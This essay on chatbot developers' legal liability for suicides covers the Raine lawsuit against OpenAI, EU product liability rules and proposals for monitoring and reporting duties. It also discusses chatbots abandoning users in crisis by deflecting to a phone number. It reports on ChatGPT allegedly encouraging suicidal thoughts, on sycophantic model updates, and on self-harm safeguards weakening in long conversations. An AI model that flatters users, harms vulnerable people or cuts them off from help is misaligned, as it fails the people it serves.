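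Actual knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which in California usually require proof that someone senior consciously disregarded the danger. Deliberate ignorance can count as actual knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined this "willful blindness" as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so merely failing to look does not qualify.

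The duty after sale fits chatbots well. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, bases this duty on four factors: whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether the seller can identify users who are probably unaware of that risk, whether it can reach them with a useful warning, and whether the risk justifies the effort of warning them. A chatbot developer can reach every user through the product and can often fix a fault overnight, so it would struggle to argue that acting was impractical.

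### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that he was 16.

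Random errors could hardly explain 377 flags. His parents say he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. Even at that rate since September, software that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless messages would have produced only about 145 false flags. But more than half of the flags had a confidence of 50% or less, so the increase in flags over time is better evidence than most of the individual flagged messages. The software could also miss obvious danger. One image that his parents consider a clear warning allegedly scored 0%.

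A score on a server does not show that any employee knew about Raine. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems scored the messages in real time, but they also cite the company's Moderation API, a service that outside developers can use. Scores that OpenAI stored at the time would show what information the company had, but scores that someone produced later by running the messages through the API would show only what it could have found out.

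Knowing that one user is in danger is different from knowing that a product is dangerous. In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the user planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is about one person's intentions, so it would be a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI knew its safeguards failed in long conversations, because such a fault affects many users.

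### Alleged changes to the suicide guidelines

Raine's parents also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules twice. On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the company allegedly dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm, and told it instead to give users space to feel heard and not to change the subject or end the conversation. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Raine's parents say his use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

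If OpenAI made these changes, it must have thought about the risk. The new instructions were not necessarily worse, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and clinicians want a chatbot to ask about suicide directly. The timing also does not show that the February change caused the heavier use. Raine may have written more because his condition was getting worse.

Whether OpenAI tested the new instructions in long conversations matters more. The complaint cites reports that the company compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week. It also infers from the GPT-5 system card that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's answers almost entirely with single prompts. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in conversations with several turns.

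OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, four months after Raine died, so the score does not prove that the company knew of the weakness earlier. But OpenAI could probably have run a similar test before the launch, which would make the weakness knowable. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, but it did not say when it had learned this.

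### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said Raine had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. This weakens his parents' case on causation but may help them prove knowledge, because what he told the chatbot was another warning that he was at risk. OpenAI also says ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times, which may be further evidence of knowledge because the software would have made those referrals in response to signs of danger.

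PC Gamer reports that OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The public therefore cannot check OpenAI's claim that the original complaint quoted them selectively.

OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the company's response "disturbing" and accused it of trying to blame everyone else. The defence is weak because a company generally remains responsible for misuse it could have foreseen. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who mentioned self-harm towards help, so it clearly expected some users to mention it.

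### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 lawsuits, including the Raine case, in a single proceeding. The order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father opposed it. Lawyers for the families who requested coordination argued that their cases involved the same product and even the same version. Evidence of what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o could therefore help many of these families, but someone harmed by a later model might need separate evidence.

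Four more lawsuits followed in San Francisco on 14 October, and the lawyers expect them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. A federal judge has also let a lawsuit over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a similar state case (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*), so two courts could judge similar evidence differently.

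The cases against Character.AI went further. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims over her 14-year-old son's death to proceed. Tech Justice Law, which represented her, says the judge found that she had sufficiently alleged that Google, which had helped Character.AI, had "actual knowledge" of the chatbot's harms. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so this was not a finding that Google knew. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what either company had known.

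State governments may obtain more evidence. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over users' safety, and the company said it would respond "constructively" (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI that month. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate lawsuits under their consumer protection laws (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already had protections for children and that the company would keep improving them.

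The eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They rely partly on whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known about the dangers. Consumer protection cases can centre on the difference between what a company told the public and what it knew, so the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A system card that discloses a regression is evidence for both sides, because it shows that OpenAI knew about the problem and disclosed it.

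### A developer that did not look

It is possible that nobody read the flags on Raine's messages. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times and based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, found that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in early 2025, while ChatGPT was becoming more sycophantic. This is compatible with the parents' allegations, because software could have scored every message without anyone using the scores to look for people in danger.

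In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. These warnings are limited evidence in the Raine case, because they suggested delusions more than suicide and came only weeks before Raine's death.

A more relevant warning dates from 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how one of its models handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later said that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The model she tested was much older than GPT-4o, but a company that has found such a problem has good reason to test its later models for it.

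The evidence on sycophancy is stronger. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, so a court could find that OpenAI should have had one before its April 2025 update. When OpenAI withdrew that update, it restored a late-March version to avoid losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding, although that version was also too sycophantic. After Altman publicly called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, OpenAI could hardly deny actual knowledge of the problem. The April update cannot have contributed to Raine's death, because OpenAI released it two weeks afterwards.

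A negligence claim can succeed even if the developer never looked for self-harm signals and so had no actual knowledge of them. The *Restatement* accepts that constant monitoring is too burdensome for most sellers, but a seller with reasonable grounds to suspect a serious hidden risk may have to investigate. Courts traditionally expect makers of prescription drugs and medical devices to keep testing and monitoring their products. A chatbot developer has the conversations on its own servers. OpenAI was already searching its users' conversations for fraud, which makes it harder to argue that searching them for self-harm signals was too burdensome.

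OpenAI could reply that the need for a search is obvious only in hindsight, and that searching for signs of mental illness is more intrusive than searching for fraud. But privacy is a much weaker objection to counting self-harm signals than to having people read the conversations.

For more recent harm, OpenAI would find it very difficult to say it did not know. Since October 2025 it has published its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, along with several test results that got worse. A lawsuit over a death in late 2026 would probably focus on what the company did with that knowledge.

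### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A developer's ignorance will soon matter less in the European Union, where a new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Even a manufacturer that was not negligent has to compensate people for harm caused by its defective product, including death, injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health.

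The 1985 directive let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The new directive, which replaces it, removes this defence for defects caused by software updates, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, while the manufacturer still controls the product. If an update makes a chatbot's replies to suicidal people dangerous, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the original version was safe.

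A manufacturer can still use the state-of-the-art defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The manufacturer has to prove this, and it is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever its own staff knew. The relevant period now includes the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control. For a hosted chatbot, that lasts until the developer switches it off. If researchers published a reliable test for a dangerous fault in March, a developer whose chatbot still had the fault in June could hardly say it was undiscoverable.

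Families will still face several obstacles. They normally have to prove the defect and the causal link, although a court can presume either one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. A death in which the chatbot's role is only "possible" might not meet that standard. The directive also does not treat information as a product, so a developer might argue that a dangerous answer is information and not a software defect. The family would reply that its complaint is about how the software behaves, such as a safeguard that fails after many messages. A chatbot that was already on the market may also stay under the old rules until the developer replaces or substantially modifies it, which would rarely take long at the pace of development in 2026.

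### When monitoring costs more than ignorance

If a family's chance of winning depends on proving what the developer knew, monitoring can increase the developer's legal risk. It prevents some harm, but it also creates records that families can use in court. Raine's parents have already cited OpenAI's system card and its statement about long conversations as evidence of what it knew.

The table uses invented figures to illustrate the problem. They are based on the assumption that every harmed family sues and that each successful claim costs the developer $10 million.

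| Situation | Harmed families | Chance that each wins | Expected payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100 | 5% | $50 million |
| Monitoring | 60 | 30% | $180 million |
| Monitoring, with protected reports | 60 | 8% | $48 million |
| No monitoring, but courts presume knowledge | 100 | 40% | $400 million |

In this example, monitoring spares 40 families but costs the developer an extra $130 million in payouts. Because monitoring makes each family six times as likely to win, it would have to prevent more than five-sixths of the harm to reduce total payouts. The threat of punitive damages makes ignorance even more attractive to the developer, since conscious disregard requires awareness of the danger.

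Real companies have reasons to monitor that the example leaves out. Good records can show that a developer acted carefully, which would lower a family's chance of winning a lawsuit. Baker McKenzie advises companies to assess their chatbots and document their safeguards now, because waiting for lawsuits or regulators is likely to cost more. Bad publicity is another reason to monitor, and OpenAI started searching for self-harm signals without a final judgment against it. But a company can document its safeguards without measuring how often they fail.

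Strict liability, as in the EU directive, reduces a developer's incentive to stay ignorant because a family does not have to prove what the developer knew. Some incentive remains because the developer's records may still help the family prove a defect or a causal link.

### Ways to stop rewarding ignorance

Legislators could require monitoring, just as drug companies must collect reports of harm even though those reports can become evidence in lawsuits against them. In the example, a fine would make monitoring worthwhile only if it exceeded $130 million plus the cost of the monitoring, or twice that total if the regulator caught only half of violators. The duty would also have to specify what to measure, or a developer could choose tests that were unlikely to find anything. A clear duty would also help families, because breaking a safety law in California can help to establish negligence.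 People injured by a violation of SB 243 can already sue.

Another option is to protect reports from use in court. US law keeps federal accident investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits over plane crashes but allows the facts they gathered. A similar rule for chatbots could protect a developer's report to a regulator and its analysis of what went wrong, while letting families obtain the conversations and test results.

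In the example, protection works on its own only if it reduces each family's chance of winning from 30% to about 8%. About five families would then receive compensation instead of 18. That is a lot for families to lose in exchange for information that a regulator could demand. Narrow protection makes more sense as an addition to a mandatory duty, because it could encourage staff to write candidly about mistakes.

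Courts could also draw an adverse inference from missing logs, assuming that the logs would have supported the family. In the example, monitoring would then cost the developer much less than not monitoring. The EU directive already has a similar rule. If a family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to do so.

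US courts can draw a similar inference when a company destroys evidence, but usually only if the company expected a lawsuit. A developer that never recorded which model version answered has not destroyed any evidence, so the inference works properly only if a law says what developers must record and for how long.

Such a law should limit the inference, because otherwise developers might keep every conversation indefinitely to protect themselves. A missing transcript should not count against a developer if the user deleted it or the required storage period had ended. Records of the model version, the classifier's scores and test results contain far less private information, so a developer would have little excuse for losing them.

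## Which surveillance duties would fit chatbots

A law can require a developer to record which model version answered a user and how that version scored on tests, but someone outside the company still has to look at the records. Clinicians, researchers and advocacy groups have proposed several ways to arrange such outside review, many of them borrowed from medicine.

### The main proposals

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines to the MHRA. The essay is mainly about delusions, but the adapted scheme would also cover other mental health harms. Doctors would ask patients with new psychiatric symptoms about chatbot use, as they already ask about drugs. Developers would test for psychological safety before release and publish the results. Regulators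 would require incident reports and allow outside audits. The essay argues that doctors see the patients but not the model, developers have the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have legal powers but no reports to act on.

The survey *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gives some idea of what a public channel might collect. It analysed 185 accounts that people submitted online over about six months, 90 of them from relatives, friends or partners. These second-hand accounts are valuable because no classifier can detect what a family notices at home. But everyone who responded already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so the accounts can't show how common harm is. They also arrived too slowly, at about one a day for all chatbots together, to show whether last week's update made things worse.

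Mengesha and colleagues argue that conversations about self-harm are too private for individual incident reports to measure, so a regulator needs surveys and periodic reports from developers that include exposure data. Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that technology companies neither monitor harms carefully nor report them openly, although OpenAI published its first estimates later the same month. In April 2026 the AMA, which represents American doctors, urged Congress to require continuous safety monitoring and reports of adverse events. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a one-page brief by four researchers from several institutions, also recommends giving outside auditors access to the models and appointing independent evaluators.

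*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that companies share anonymised records with researchers and health authorities, including worrying conversations after which nobody reported harm. Without these conversations, researchers can't tell whether a pattern they find in harmful conversations is just as common in harmless ones.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a federal duty of care towards minors, with safety tests and published results. The advocacy group points out that large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose worries more about too much law. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety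 bills, which Ambrose fears will create a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. A duty to publish each version's failure rate would fit those preferences, so the two sides may agree more readily on surveillance than on bans or age checks.

### What users could lose

Badly designed duties could take away help that works. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* cites early randomised trials in which generative AI therapy chatbots significantly reduced symptoms. Users said they felt about as much trust, and were about as willing to share sensitive things, as in ordinary therapy. The trials tested products designed for treatment, so they don't show that ChatGPT has the same effect. But many people use general-purpose chatbots for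 similar help. In a survey cited in the Stanford brief, 49% of people who reported mental health problems had used chatbots for support.

The easiest way for a developer to avoid bad answers about suicide is to have the chatbot give a phone number and stop. Suppose a chatbot has 150,000 conversations a week with people who show signs of suicidal planning, and it answers badly in 2% of them. If the regulator counts only bad answers, the developer can cut the weekly count from 3,000 to zero by ending all 150,000 conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting someone off like this effectively abandons them in a crisis and may itself be harmful.

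Adam's Law could encourage such caution. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. The aim is sensible, but a cautious company might train its chatbot to stop comforting children. The law also limits a child's session to one hour unless a parent changes the setting, with no exception for a teenager in crisis.

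A regulator can remove much of the incentive to abandon users by counting abandonment as a failure. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, commercial chatbots sometimes give dangerous information and sometimes fail to direct people to crisis help, and no existing regulatory framework for AI mental health tools addresses both problems. A good test would measure both and also penalize a chatbot for deflecting someone who still wants to talk. Bentley and colleagues note that there is no universal standard for chatbot safety. Their open-source test could supply part of one, because it already rates whether a chatbot asks directly about suicide.

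### Who would have to comply

People mention suicide to whichever chatbot they are using, which is a reason to cover every chatbot. A law could instead cover only companion apps, because people are especially likely to confide in a product designed to form a relationship. An analysis from the California Legislature cites an estimate of more than 100 such apps worldwide. But a narrow definition could exclude ChatGPT, which probably has far more conversations about suicide than most companion apps.

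Large providers have most of the users and can best afford to comply. If the law covered only them, though, teenagers might move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, a risk that Americans for Responsible Innovation raises about voluntary commitments too. The duties need to be divided differently for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can test a model before release, but only a company that offers a service based on it has conversations to monitor. When someone runs the model on their own computer, nobody can monitor the conversations without spying on them.

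The duties should probably cover any company that offers the public open-ended conversation, and require more work from companies with more users. The American Innovators Network argued that AB 2023, a companion bill to Adam's Law, would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Children's Advocacy Institute thought the same bill did too little to protect children.

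Some duties would take a small company little time. If an app has 100,000 weekly users and 0.15% of them have one relevant conversation each, a clinician could read the resulting 150 conversations in about 12 hours. Comparing versions takes longer. Reviewing 3,100 test conversations for each new version, enough to test whether it is no worse than the last within a margin of one percentage point, would take about 260 hours. Small developers would need a shared automated test, perhaps maintained by a public body. Many also build on another company's model, so the supplier could publish full results for the model while the small developer ran a shorter test on the finished app.

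The duties also have to outlast the company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under licence. Whoever takes over a model should also receive its safety records and list of known risks.

### What would trigger a report

If every self-harm signal triggered a report, ChatGPT alone could produce more than a million a week. The argument for such a broad trigger is that the company would not get to decide which cases matter. But Hanson warns that too many false reports could overwhelm the system and use up money that could go to research. Reporting only deaths would be manageable, but it would leave out most of the dangerous answers. Relying on complaints would miss people who have nobody to complain on their behalf.

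A regulator could combine these triggers. The developer would send an individual report on any death or serious injury that someone blames on the chatbot or that the developer's own reviewers suspect the chatbot caused. The developer would also notify the regulator within days if a version's failure rate crossed a set limit, and report everything else in quarterly totals. Clinicians would check a random sample of conversations to find failures that nobody complained about.

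Software can help sort the reports. FDA specialists cited in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* consider current AI useful for ranking drug-safety reports by priority and coding their contents, as long as people check its output before it affects a regulator's decision.

### Who would receive the reports

A health regulator such as the FDA or the MHRA has experience judging individual cases. An AI authority is better equipped to examine a model. An attorney general can take the company to court, but companies may be less candid in reports to a potential opponent in court. Dividing the reports among them would make patterns harder to see. Mengesha and colleagues found that the EU's AI incident reports already go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine or publish them.

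A health regulator seems the best single recipient for reports because the hardest decisions are clinical, such as whether a reply made someone's state worse. It would need its own engineers, a duty to share reports with the AI authority, and clearer limits on which products it oversees. Healthcare Dive reports that the AMA wants Congress to have the FDA clarify which AI tools are general wellness products and which the agency should review. That would help with therapy apps, but chatbots can move from casual talk to therapeutic advice within one conversation, so the reporting duty should not depend on how a chatbot is classified.

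### Which updates need testing first

Testing only new models would be inexpensive, but it would miss system prompt changes that make answers worse. Testing every change would catch more problems but cause more delay. Adam's Law is between these options, requiring a risk assessment only for updates that make a material change. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) suggests that a new model, a memory upgrade or retraining for a warmer tone could each qualify. But the company has to decide whether a change is material before it has test results to inform that decision.

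Automated tests can take hours instead of weeks, so a large developer could run a fixed set on every change, including prompt changes. Clinicians would review a sample only when the developer changed the model, memory, router or classifiers.

Delay can also cause harm. If an update would cut bad answers from 4% to 2%, each week of delay would mean bad answers in 3,000 more conversations for a chatbot with 150,000 relevant conversations a week. An exception for urgent safety fixes avoids this, but it needs a deadline for the test, say three days. Otherwise a company could call any update a safety fix and never test it.

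Releasing an update gradually also limits the damage if the tests missed a problem. *The Problem of Atypicality* (2025) proposes certifying language models for psychiatry in stages that a regulator can reverse. Developers of general-purpose chatbots could use a simpler version. If the developer gave an update to 10% of users first, the chatbot in the example would have about 15,000 relevant conversations a week on the new version. Collecting the 3,800 needed to detect a rise in bad answers from 2% to 3% would take less than two days, although reviewing them would take longer.

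### What the public and researchers would see

Some confidentiality is reasonable because a company with a better detector finds more self-harm signals, which could make its chatbot look more dangerous than a competitor's. Publishing rates for each version, and how the developer measured them, would reduce this problem. The most useful figures would be the number of relevant conversations, the share with undesired responses, and the version's score compared with the best earlier model's on the same test. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* also recommends that companies commit to publishing their safety experiments whatever the results, since otherwise they can publish only the favourable ones.

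Outsiders can't use totals to check whether the developer judged individual conversations correctly. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest secure logs that investigators could use like an aircraft's flight recorder, but they acknowledge the serious privacy concerns. Hanson explains why anonymising the logs is not enough. One method under US health privacy law removes 18 kinds of identifying detail, but this often takes out context needed to understand what the person meant. If those details stay in, a language model may be able to work out who wrote the text.

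Researchers could instead analyse conversations on a secure server and take away only their results. The sample would come from users who had agreed to take part. Conversations linked to a reported death or injury would need separate rules, because the person may be dead or too ill to consent. This arrangement would avoid giving copies of intimate conversations to every research group that asked, though they could still leak.

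### One update under four sets of rules

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has 100 million weekly users and counts as a companion chatbot in California. Its developer tests an update on 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, and undesired responses rise from 40 to 70. The update also greatly improves replies to people with delusions, so the developer releases it on 1 December 2026, which is day 0. In real use, the share of relevant conversations with undesired responses rises from 2% to 4%, but the developer does not know this yet. On day 14 a mother emails customer support. Her 24-year-old son has died by suicide, and she says the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

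The table shows what would happen under current California law, under reporting rules like those for medicines in the US, under rules like those for devices in the EU, and under a combined scheme. The assumed minimum score in the device-style plan is 90% acceptable replies.

| Day | California's SB 243 | Drug-style rules | Device-style rules | Combined scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No test required | No report due | Update passes with 93% | Update fails the no-worse test; developer uses an exception and discloses the decline |
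| 4 | – | – | – | Developer restores the old version for people at risk |
| 7 | – | – | Weekly sample shows a rising trend | – |
| 14 | No duty to report the death | 15-day period starts | 10-day period starts | 10-day period starts |
| 24 | – | – | Report on the death due | Report on the death due |
| 29 | – | Report on the death due | – | – |
| 212 | First annual referral total due | – | – | – |

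#### Current California law

Under SB 243, the company doesn't have to tell the state about the lower test scores or the mother's email. The mother can sue, but she would have to show that a violation of the law injured her or her son. If the chatbot gave her son a crisis number in December, the company will count it as a referral in its first annual report, due in July 2027. If versions last about 36 days, as ChatGPT's did in 2026, the company will have replaced the model five times by then.

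The outcome would be somewhat different for a 16-year-old after July 2027, because Adam's Law would require the company to take reasonable measures to reduce any risk it found when assessing the update. A public prosecutor could seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one. The company would still not have to report the death to a regulator.

#### Drug-style and device-style rules

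Under drug-style rules, the mother's email is enough for a valid case. The developer must report the death by day 29, but could wait for the next quarterly summary if its list of known risks already includes suicide deaths. These rules apply only after a person is harmed, so nobody has to act on the lower test scores, even though by day 14 the update has already led to undesired responses in about 6,000 more conversations than the old version would have.

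Device-style rules do better in this case. The minimum score doesn't stop the update, because a score can fall from 96% to 93% and still be above 90%. But if clinicians check 2,000 relevant conversations a week, they will almost certainly notice the doubled failure rate in the first week. The developer may have to report the trend, so it has good reason to investigate a week before the mother writes. But the trend rule sets no deadline for restoring the old version, so a company could spend weeks discussing whether the improvement for people with delusions outweighs the decline.

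#### The combined scheme

Under the combined scheme, the developer must show before release that undesired responses have risen by no more than one percentage point. In its test, they rose by three points, with a 95% confidence interval from about one to five, so the update fails. The developer would normally have to fix the update, but here it uses an exception for updates with a large safety benefit elsewhere. It must publish the increase, keep the old version available and set a rollback threshold, a result that would oblige it to restore that version.

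Clinicians check 500 relevant conversations a day. This takes them about 42 hours a day in total, which costs about $1.5 million a year at $100 an hour. The threshold is 45 undesired responses in the first three days after the update. The chance of reaching it is about 0.6% if the update changed nothing and about 98% if the true rate of undesired responses is 4%.

The clinicians find 61, so on day 4 the router starts sending conversations with self-harm signals to the old version. People with delusions keep the improved version unless they also show a self-harm signal, in which case the developer has to decide which version is safer for them. By day 4, the update has caused undesired responses in about 1,700 extra conversations. Some will still occur afterward because the router can't redirect people if it misses their self-harm signals.

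When the mother writes on day 14, the developer looks up which version answered her son. The records show that he wrote about suicide on day 2, when he got the new version, and again on day 11, when he got the old one. The developer sends the regulator both conversations by day 24, along with the test results and the number of people who used each version. This evidence can't establish whether he would have lived without the update. But investigators can run his messages through both versions many times to see how often each gives a dangerous reply, and check whether other families have reported the same thing.
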